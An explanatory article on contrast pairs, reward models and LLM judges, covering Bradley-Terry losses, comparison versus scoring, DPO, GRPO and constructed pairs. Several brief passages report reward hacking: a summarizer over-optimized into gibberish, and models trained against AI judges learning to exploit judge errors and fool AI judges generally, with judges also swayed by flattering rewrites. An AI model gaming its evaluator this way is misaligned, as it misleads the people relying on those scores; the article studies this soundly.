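# Contrast pairs: training a model to judge which of two documents better serves a goal

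## What is a contrast pair, and why compare documents instead of scoring them?

A contrast pair consists of two documents, a stated goal, and a label showing which document serves the goal better. The goal is the purpose or criterion for comparing them. The document labeled better is the winner, and the other is the loser. AI developers train models on large numbers of these pairs so that the models can judge documents that no person has had time to read.

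Suppose a city councillor is deciding whether to fund a flood barrier and has two memos about it. Memo A gives the barrier's cost, the risk of flooding with and without it, and the alternatives. Memo B covers the same subject but omits the cost. If the goal is to help the councillor decide on the funding, Memo A is better, because the councillor needs to know the cost to vote sensibly. A different goal could reverse the label. If the goal were to explain to residents how flood barriers work, the cost would hardly matter and Memo B might do better.

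An evaluator is any model trained to judge documents. One common kind, the reward model, gives each document a single number. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small output layer that converts its internal representation of a text into a score. To compare the two memos, they run the model on each memo separately, along with the goal, and see which scores higher. Another kind, the generative judge, is a language model that writes out its reasoning and then names the winner. It usually receives the goal and both memos in one prompt, with instructions on how to judge.

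Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, instead use "contrast pair" to mean two matched prompts used to find a direction in a model's activations (its internal numerical states).

### What developers use evaluators for

Ranking is the most direct use. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a user writes a criterion, several language models compare the items two at a time, and the results are used to compute Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rate players. A developer can also have a model write many answers to one question and keep only the one that a reward model scores highest, which is called best-of-N sampling.

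Developers also use evaluators to filter training text. The web has far more text than they want to train on, so they score pages and keep the better ones. QuRating, one such method, starts from comparisons because its developers found that language models compare texts more reliably than they score them.

The most consequential use of a model trained on contrast pairs is as a reward model, which supplies the reward for training another model. Suppose a developer wants a model that writes good briefing memos. The writing model drafts a memo on a new question, such as a bus lane, and the reward model scores the draft as an answer to that question. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains by trial and error, then adjusts the writing model to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely and drafts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times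 without a person reading anything. The writing model is not trained on the contrast pairs themselves. It learns from them only through the scores, so it also learns whatever the reward model got wrong. Some developers skip the reward model and fine-tune the writing model directly on the pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) lists this practice alongside reward modelling.

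### Early history

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone described in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to use comparisons to place things on a scale when they can't be measured directly. His examples included handwriting, children's drawings and English compositions. The investigator first had to specify which quality the judges would compare. In a contrast pair, the goal specifies that quality.

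Thurstone then used people's inconsistency as his unit of measurement. Someone who compares the same two specimens repeatedly will not always pick the same one, and the closer the specimens are in quality, the more evenly the picks split. In the simplest version of his law, the unit is the typical fluctuation in how good a specimen seems from one look to the next. A specimen that wins 84% of the time lies about 1.4 units above its rival, and a 50% win rate means the distance is zero. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a related model, now standard in reward modelling, that turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that one beats the other.

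*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought comparisons into the training of large neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they preferred, or marked the two as equally good or impossible to compare. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices while training an agent on the model's scores. As the agent learned, people compared new clips of it. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, though nobody had written a formula to score them. Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly, and in Pong it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored.

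OpenAI researchers then applied the approach to text. In their first summarization project, labellers often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, which hurt the quality of the trained models. For a second project, published in 2020 as *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the researchers supervised the labellers much more closely. They trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, paid contractors to pick the better of two summaries of the same post, and trained a reward model to predict those picks. They then used reinforcement learning to make the summarizer earn high rewards. This last step ran to a million summaries and included a penalty for drifting too far from the summarizer's original way of writing.

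People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a model about nine times larger that had only imitated human summaries. When the researchers weakened the penalty and pushed harder for reward, the summaries eventually got worse, to the point of near-gibberish about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" gymnastics.

### Why comparing is often easier

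Scores depend on the rater as well as the document. A strict rater might give Memo A a 6 out of ten and Memo B a 4, while a lenient rater gives them 9 and 7. Both think Memo A is better by two points, but if a developer pools their scores, the lenient rater's 7 for Memo B ranks above the strict rater's 6 for Memo A. This happens because the same score means different things from different raters. Asking each rater which memo is better avoids the problem, since they no longer use a scale. Comparisons also don't require raters to be more precise than they can be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes a rater who cannot choose between 7.3 and 8.1 for an answer but can confidently pick the more accurate of two.

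In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each experiment had 100 participants. Some, chosen at random, entered a number for every item, and the rest picked the item with the larger number from each pair. To mark both groups the same way, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

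| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
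| Identifying piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing had lower error and took less time than scoring on every task. Some of the time saved is presumably because comparing two items requires one answer instead of two. The margins in accuracy vary a great deal, and the smallest is for taglines, the task closest to judging prose. Taglines and search results have no true answer, so error on those tasks means how often participants disagreed with each other. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting, which would explain why they compare better when asked to do so directly.

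Christiano and colleagues also found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. To check whether comparisons would still help if the scores were perfect, they used the true rewards built into their test tasks. On the simulated robots, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to exact scores, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither had a consistent advantage.

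### The case against comparing

A comparison carries less information than a rating from 0 to 100, because it answers one yes-or-no question while the rating can take about a hundred values. Shah and colleagues show that if people make *n* judgments spread evenly over *d* items, the worst-case squared error per item for scores is *dσ²/n*, where *σ* is the noise in a single score. The same expression holds for comparisons, up to a constant factor, with the noise of a comparison in place of *σ*. Extra data therefore helps both methods at the same rate, and the choice depends on how much less noisy the comparisons are. The theorem doesn't give a break-even point, because its upper and lower bounds on the constant are at least 400,000-fold apart. In practice, Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers and using comparisons only if they are clean enough.

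Comparing documents also takes many more judgments than scoring them. Ranking 100 memos by showing every pair in both orders to three AI judges takes 29,700 judgments, while having each judge score every memo once takes 300. Using only a sample of the pairs reduces the number of judgments but makes the ranking somewhat less precise.

AI judges may have less difficulty with scores than people do, because a single model applies one scale to everything, which mostly removes the problem of strict and lenient raters. Still, *Who can we trust?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that models' comparisons tend to be more stable than their scores and closer to human judgment. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found no such advantage when GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, ranked 232 papers submitted to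 a machine learning conference by their abstracts. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.42 when the model scored papers from 1 to 10 and 0.41 when it compared them. Averaging five scores per paper, which took as many calls to the model as the comparisons did, raised the correlation to 0.48.

The model gave 97% of its scores between 6 and 8, which made the numbers themselves nearly useless. With a pass mark of 6, scoring caught only 4% of the papers that human reviewers had put below that mark, while comparing caught 66%. Huang and Zhou traced this difference to where the scores fell on the scale. When they reran the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's pass mark to match the true rejection rate, scoring gave slightly better decisions than comparing, with about a quarter of the calls. This worked because higher scores still tended to go to better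 papers. A better statistical fit to the comparisons might narrow the gap, since the researchers used an Elo calculation whose results depend on the order of the matches.

Comparing two documents can also magnify differences that are irrelevant to the goal. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that an AI judge had ranked second and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting reversed about 35% of verdicts when the judge compared answers and 9% when it scored them one at a time. In a separate test with answers of equal quality, the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, but gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring answers separately. Scoring may be steadier partly because it is coarser, since a judge that gives nearly everything the same score will also miss small real differences.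 The four judges were open models from 2024.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, also found that models picked winners between answers they scored almost equally. Two small OpenAI models gave average scores of about 9.3 and 9.4 to the paired answers in a set of 29 questions. When each comparison was repeated 50 times, about one verdict in seven went against the majority. One judge's comparisons can also be inconsistent with each other. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports cycles in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A reward model that gives each document a single score can't reproduce such a cycle, so if it is trained on all three labels, it must get at least one wrong.

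### What a pair leaves out

The label on the flood-barrier pair records only that Memo A serves the councillor better than Memo B. Memo A could still be a bad memo, since its cost figure might be ten years out of date. And if someone pairs Memo B with a memo about parking permits, Memo B wins, whether or not it gives a cost. The label also doesn't record the quality gap, meaning how much better the winner is.

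Reward models have the same problem. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so training on pairs doesn't determine what a score of 0 or 3 means. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore advises developers to test a reward model on pairs held back from training and on the behaviour it produces, rather than treat its raw score as a measure of quality.

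This matters in best-of-N sampling, where the highest-scoring answer may be merely the least bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of unacceptable answers getting through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. Their remedy is to let labellers reject every answer they are shown.

A reward model trained on such choices gives a score of zero to a document that a labeller is as likely to accept as to reject. The quality needed to reach zero can differ between prompts, since people tolerate small errors in a story that they would not accept in a factual answer. Rho and Lee then had a model write answers in small batches, stopping when one scored high enough and returning no answer if none did. In a test on film reviews, this cut the failures by 70% compared with ordinary best-of-N sampling, but film reviews are much simpler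 than funding decisions. Labellers for an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, could also mark both answers as invalid, but the mark was used only to discard those pairs before training.

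## How does a pair become a training signal?

The label on a contrast pair records only which document better serves the goal. Training a reward model means adjusting a huge number of values inside it, each by a small amount and in a particular direction. To work out these adjustments, developers use the label and the model's scores to compute a loss, a number that is high when the scores disagree with the label and low when they agree. Training adjusts the values to reduce the loss.

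### From a label to a loss

The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every document a positive strength. The chance that Memo A beats Memo B is A's share of their combined strength, so if A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three times out of four. Reward models produce scores that can be negative, so Lambert defines each strength as *e* raised to the power of the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength then gives

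*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)) = sigmoid(*d*),

where *d* is A's score minus B's. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula by treating both scores as noisy and assuming that the difference between them follows a logistic distribution. This is a bell curve much like the normal curve in Thurstone's law, with slightly fatter tails.

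The loss for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner. If *d* now stands for the winner's score minus the loser's, the loss is −log sigmoid(*d*). Minimizing the total loss over all pairs makes the full set of labels as probable as possible under the model.

Training on a pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with equal strength. That strength is the size of the slope of this loss, 1 − sigmoid(*d*), which is also the probability that the model gave to the wrong document.

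| Score difference *d* | Probability given to the label | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right, fairly confident) | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 (wrong, fairly confident) | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by 2 points produces an update about a seventh as large as one that it ranks wrongly by 2 points, so training concentrates on the model's mistakes. If a pair is mislabeled, it produces the largest updates when the model ranks the two documents correctly.

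The push gets smaller as *d* grows but never reaches zero. A reward model that sees the same pairs repeatedly will therefore keep widening their score differences, whatever the true quality gap. Lambert reports that most developers go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Overlapping pairs cause a similar problem. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and nine answers make 36 pairs. Shuffling these pairs into the data individually led to overfitting, so the researchers kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses.

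### Which features get the credit

Suppose a very simple reward model scores a memo using only three features: the number of decision-relevant facts, the length in pages, and the number of errors. Memo A is (3, 2, 1) and Memo B is (1, 2, 1), so they differ only in the number of facts. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. All the weights start at zero, so both memos score 0 and the push is 0.5.

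Training raises A's score by increasing the weight on every feature A contains. With a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the step size, this adds 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, 2, 1) = (0.15, 0.1, 0.05) to the weights. On its own, that step would teach the model to reward errors. But training also lowers B's score, which subtracts 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2, 1) = (0.05, 0.1, 0.05). The total update is (0.1, 0, 0). The changes to the length and error weights cancel because the memos have the same length and number of errors, so only the weight on decision-relevant facts goes up. Memo A now scores 0.3 and Memo B 0.1, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598.

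The weight on errors is still zero, though errors surely matter to the councillor. The model can learn that they matter only from a pair in which one memo has more errors than the other. If Memo A had been longer as well as better informed, the weight on length would have increased too.

This simple model can't take the goal into account. If the goal were to explain flood barriers to residents and the label named Memo B, the update would go in the opposite direction and undo the first one. Real reward models take both the goal and the document as input, so they can form features such as "gives the cost, and the reader has to vote on the funding", which apply under one goal but not the other.

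In a neural network, training changes the features as well as the weights, but much of the same arithmetic still applies. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits the size of a Bradley-Terry update into two factors: how wrong the model's prediction is, and how far apart the two documents are in its internal representation. If Memo A had one more relevant fact than Memo B instead of two, the first update would be (0.05, 0, 0), half as large, although the model would be just as undecided. Pairs of nearly identical documents isolate the difference that matters, but the model learns less from each pair.

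### Why scores for different goals don't compare

Both documents in a pair also share the goal, so anything the model adds to a score because of the goal alone cancels too. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

For example, suppose Memo A scores 1.2 and Memo B scores 0.4 for the flood-barrier decision. Scores of 6.2 and 5.4 would give the same difference, and so the same loss and push. A bus-lane memo that scores 3 would rank above both flood memos in the first case and below both in the second, and nothing in the training pairs favours either case. This does no harm when a developer ranks drafts written for the same goal, but it can do a lot of harm when a developer keeps every document that scores above 2, whatever its goal.

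Statisticians who fit Bradley-Terry scores to a fixed list of items have the same problem and solve it with a convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals from a language model's comparisons, makes the strengths sum to one. Neither convention makes scores comparable across separate lists, since an average proposal from a weak year would get about the same score as an average one from a strong year.

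Another remedy is to compare every new answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, argue that uneven score levels across prompts can make reinforcement learning unstable, because the algorithm responds incorrectly to the size of the rewards. Their reward is the probability that the new answer beats the reference, averaged over both orders of presentation, so an answer identical to its reference gets 0.5. Rewards are then comparable across prompts only to the extent that the references are equally good, because a mediocre answer can get a high reward against a weak reference. Rho and Lee's option of rejecting every answer, described earlier, sets the zero point without a reference.

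Scores can also depend on which pairs the developer collected. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this happens whenever the real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. In a cycle like the one described earlier, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. X will score highest if the dataset has mostly X–Y and Y–Z pairs, but Y will score highest if it has mostly Y–Z and Z–X pairs.

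### Learning from one comparison per document

Bradley and Terry designed their method for contests in which each competitor plays many times. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots, works this way. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites figures of 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 matches per chatbot. In reward modelling, each document usually appears in only one pair, so *N* documents have *N*/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each document, which takes at least on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. Even with enough comparisons, the method would give no score to a document that had never been compared.

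Reward models avoid both problems by learning one function from a document's features to its score, rather than estimating a separate score for each document. Every pair helps to fit that function. In the three-feature example, one comparison changed the weight on decision-relevant facts, which changes the score of every memo that contains such facts. Statisticians made this extension in the 1970s, and with a linear function it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two documents' features.

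Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks. They assume that a fixed embedding (a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer) contains the information needed to judge the answer, and that the true reward changes smoothly with the embedding. The network's predicted probabilities then approach the true ones as the number of pairs grows. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slower for longer embeddings, and language models' embeddings often have thousands of numbers. The theorem is therefore a reason to think the method is sound in principle, but a developer can't use it to work out whether 40,000 pairs are enough.

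The proof also indicates that evenly matched pairs determine the scores most precisely. The error in the score difference is roughly the error in the predicted probability *p* divided by *p*(1 − *p*). This divisor is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 for a pair that one side wins 99% of the time, so the same small error in probability produces an error in the score difference about 25 times larger for the lopsided pair. Lopsided pairs therefore establish which document is better but leave the size of the score difference very uncertain.

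For some uses, only the order of the scores matters. Best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring answer, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the choice. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model only needs to get the order right, and that the Bradley-Terry loss is one of several ways to do this. Their alternative ignores the pairing and labels every winner 1 and every loser 0. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the separate documents and uses the classifier's raw output as the score.

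From zero weights, the classifier's first step on the two memos would also be (0.1, 0, 0). At the second step, the push would be about 0.43 on Memo A and 0.52 on Memo B, so length and errors would no longer cancel exactly. The Bradley-Terry loss always cancels them exactly within a pair, while the classifier has to learn to do so from many pairs.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs, using each reward model to choose the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The Bradley-Terry models led in that range, but their performance fell more as the error rate rose towards 38%. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with simulated mistakes that were more common when two answers were close in quality. Human mistakes may follow other patterns. The study also fitted small models to a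 language model's embeddings, while most developers adjust the whole language model, so it is unclear how much of the classifiers' advantage carries over.

Some kinds of training also depend on how far apart the scores are, not just their order. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(score/*β*), up to a common factor, where *β* is the strength of the penalty. With *β* = 1, if two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Raising the difference to 3 keeps the order the same but makes the higher-scoring answer about 20 times as likely.

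In another experiment, Sun and colleagues labelled pairs of answers to different prompts. Reward models trained on these pairs were better than those trained on answers to the same prompt, especially when answers to the same prompt were of similar quality. Such comparisons could also determine the constants that ordinary pairs leave undetermined. But these pairs aren't contrast pairs in the sense used here, because the two documents have different goals. A reward model can label them by subtracting two scores, but a person would have to answer the much stranger question of whether a flood memo serves the councillor better than a bus-lane memo serves the transport committee.

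### Adding ratings and preference strength

Little evidence directly compared pairs with ratings until *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both for the same answers. Labellers rated each of two answers to a prompt on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers removed pairs on which the labellers disagreed too much or had no overall preference, which left 7,118. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the two kinds of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which an evaluator must pick the better of two answers.

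They tried three losses on the pairs. The standard Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strong the preference was. The other two use the strength of the preference, *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3. With the margin loss, −log sigmoid(*d* − *m*), a stronger preference needs a larger score difference *d* to reach the same loss. The scaled loss, −*m* log sigmoid(*d*), multiplies the standard loss by *m*, which is like training on a "much better" pair three times.

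| Training labels and loss | RewardBench, from the base model | RewardBench, starting from the ratings-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Pairs, standard loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Pairs, margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Pairs, scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Training on pairs alone scored 92.7 at best, about the same as the 93.0 from ratings. Training on ratings first and then on pairs with the scaled loss scored 93.7. These gaps are small, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, so a difference of a few tenths of a point may be luck.

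The losses differ most in how they treat mistakes. For a pair that labellers marked "much better", so that *m* is 3, the losses and pushes are:

| Score difference *d* | Standard: loss, push | Margin: loss, push | Scaled: loss, push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.69, 0.50 | 0.15, 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.31, 0.27 | 2.13, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.81 |
| −1 | 1.31, 0.73 | 4.02, 0.98 | 3.94, 2.19 |
| −3 | 3.05, 0.95 | 6.00, 1.00 | 9.15, 2.86 |

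With the margin loss, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points still pushes at half strength, as if the model were undecided, and the push can't exceed 1 however bad the mistake is. With the scaled loss, the push fades once the ranking is right and rises to nearly 3 when the model gets an obvious pair badly wrong. Wang and colleagues add that labellers make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs, so the scaled loss also gives more weight to the more reliable labels. Neither loss has become standard. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 and, according to Lambert, dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

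Pairs and ratings probably work well together because each provides information that the other lacks. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Replacing the labellers' direct choices with pairs made by subtracting ratings lowered the best result from 93.7 to 92.9. Ratings give the scores a fixed meaning. A model trained on them predicts helpfulness from 0 to 4, so a developer can filter documents with a single cutoff. The final model trained on pairs, by contrast, gave scores from about −33 to 3, and an answer with a score of −15 was as likely to have won its pair as lost it. The two are also mathematically compatible. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that a model that predicts each document's score accurately must also predict the differences accurately.

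### Training a judge on its own judgments

Generative judges can learn from the same labels. In the simplest method, the judge learns to give a one-word verdict without reasons. Xu and colleagues ask a language model whether one answer is better than another and train it to reply "yes" or "no". The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct word. This is close to the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model's log-odds of "yes" over "no" in place of the score difference. They show the model every pair in both orders and penalize verdicts that change with the order.

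Teaching a judge to give reasons is harder because the label doesn't include any. Wang and colleagues had labellers write explanations, then trained a model to write similar ones before naming the winner. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. Imitating people's reasons did not help in this test, which was limited because it used fewer than 7,000 pairs and free-form explanations.

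*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Con-J, a method in which the model judges each pair eight times, writing a rationale and a verdict each time. Judgments that name the labeled winner count as correct, and those that name the loser or give no clear verdict count as incorrect. The researchers then match correct judgments with incorrect ones to form new pairs, each containing two judgments about the same documents.

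They train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss without a separate reward model. In place of a score, DPO uses the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to write a given text since training began, times a constant. For one pair of judgments the loss is

−log sigmoid(*η* [log(*π*(*j*⁺)/*π*₀(*j*⁺)) − log(*π*(*j*⁻)/*π*₀(*j*⁻))]),

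where *j*⁺ is the correct judgment, *j*⁻ the incorrect one, *π* the probability under the model in training, *π*₀ the probability under the original model, and *η* the constant. Lowering the loss makes the correct judgment more likely relative to the incorrect one. As in reward modelling, the push is strongest where the model is furthest from the right answer.

When all eight judgments of a pair agree, there is nothing to contrast, so Ye and colleagues give the model a label for the better answer and ask it to write a matching judgment, once with the true label and once with the false one. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels on three private datasets. Every evaluator except GPT-4o was based on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

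| Evaluator | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, no extra training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitating correct judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

Imitating correct judgments barely helped. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model that sees only correct judgments mainly learns how they are phrased, because "Answer 1 has logical errors, so Answer 2 is better" is correct for one pair and the reverse is correct for another. An incorrect judgment of the same documents shares the phrasing, so the phrasing largely cancels when the two judgments are contrasted, just as length did for the two memos. Con-J clearly outperforms the reward model on creative writing, but its lead on mathematics and code is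 negligible.

The rationales improved less than the verdicts. With more training, they became more accurate but agreed less often with the verdicts that followed them. In one case, the judge praised an answer for its accuracy although it contained an arithmetic mistake, then correctly picked the other answer. Only the verdict is checked against the label, so a judgment with poor reasons counts as correct if its verdict happens to be right.

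### Rewarding correct verdicts

It is now more common to train the judge by reinforcement learning. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, as *S2J* (2025) describes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes judgments with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

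If two of eight judgments are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct judgment then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58.

| Correct judgments out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general formula for a correct judgment's advantage, which is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct judgments. Rare successes and rare failures therefore count the most.

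When all eight judgments are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs typically add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such sets of judgments silent groups. They become more common as the judge improves. If the judge has a 90% chance of judging a pair correctly each time, all eight judgments will be correct 43% of the time, and at 99% this rises to 92%.

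Losing pairs the judge always gets right wastes computing time but does little other harm. Losing pairs it always gets wrong does more harm, unless they are mislabeled. A reward model that ranks a pair wrongly by 2 points gets a push of 0.881, one of the strongest available. A generative judge that is just as firmly wrong gets no push from GRPO, because it never produces a correct verdict for GRPO to reinforce. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models with more problems they always failed performed worse overall, with a correlation of −0.86, though weaker models would fail more problems in any case.

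Developers have tried several remedies for unanimous groups, in which the responses are all correct or all wrong. The DAPO algorithm discards these groups and draws new ones, which saves effort but also discards the pairs that the judge always gets wrong. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) keeps unanimous groups useful by replacing the relative advantage with a fixed one, +1 for every correct response and −1 for every wrong one. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains a model to judge descriptions of emotions, adds the true answer to any group that is entirely wrong, for much the same purpose as Con-J's hints.

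*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained on about 263,000 examples. In 78% of groups, all the sampled judgments favoured the same answer. The developers had the judge also predict how helpful each answer was and penalized predictions far from the labelled values, so judgments with the same verdict could earn different rewards. This method needs labels that record how helpful each answer is, not just which one is better.

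Like Con-J, GRPO can reinforce bad reasons. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every word of a judgment the same credit, including the words that choose and weigh the criteria. If a judge correctly picks Memo A but says it wins because it has more headings, training reinforces the remark about headings along with the verdict.

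Pairs can also train a generative judge to score documents one at a time. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) has the judge score each document in a pair several times without seeing the other. A score for the winner earns a reward if it is above the loser's average score, and a score for the loser earns one if it is below the winner's average.

How a judge is trained can affect the models later trained against it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared a judge trained by imitation to name only the winner with one that reasoned first and was trained with GRPO. Models trained against the first judge learned to exploit its mistakes and scored poorly with a stronger judge. Those trained against the second scored well with the stronger judge, but partly by learning to write answers that fool AI judges in general. One of them, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B,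 scored about as well as OpenAI's far more capable o3 on a public benchmark graded by AI.

GRPO can train the writing model too, with a generative judge supplying the rewards. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the judge compared each new answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. The developers used the same order for every comparison on a prompt, so that any preference for the first or second position would affect the whole group equally and cancel when GRPO subtracted the group's average. Plain verdicts worked better as rewards than separate scores, which clustered in about a quarter of the available range. Verdicts also worked better than the judge's underlying preference strengths, which gave nearly the maximum reward for tiny or nonexistent improvements.

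## How can a pair be built so that the winner is known in advance?

All the training methods described so far start from human labels, which take time and money to collect. A developer can instead make a constructed pair, two documents made so that the winner is known in advance, for example by damaging a copy of a good memo. Constructed pairs are also easy to renew. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Taught Evaluators* that human labels go out of date as models improve, because the labels compare answers from older, weaker models.

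The label on a constructed pair is a prediction about how the construction affected the documents' quality. Each recipe below gives some reason to trust that prediction, but also mislabels some pairs.

### Damaging one copy

Suppose a developer deletes the cost paragraph from Memo A and changes nothing else. The original should be more useful than the copy to the councillor deciding on the funding. The developer doesn't need to know how good Memo A was, because the copy has all the same faults. Features that the two documents share also cancel in training, as length did in the three-feature example.

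With computer code, the damage is usually a bug. Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset that Vezora released in 2024, contains more than 55,000 pairs of a working program and a copy with a planted bug. According to *RM-R1* (2025), a model adds bugs to existing code, and the comments that point them out are then deleted. Otherwise, an evaluator could learn to look for the comments instead of the bugs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, give the same reason for deleting the comments. Both teams trained generative judges partly on this dataset, as did Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*.

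The clean-up left another difference between winners and losers. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report in *When Data is the Algorithm* that the winners include explanations of the code, while the losers do not flag their bugs. In some pairs the two programs do the same thing, and the winner just has more commentary. An evaluator trained on such pairs may learn to prefer well-commented code. The researchers also scored five datasets with a separate reward model, which agreed with 70% to 80% of the labels in four of them and with a larger share in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs. They suggest this is because faults in code are easier to spot, but the extra commentary could explain some of the difference.

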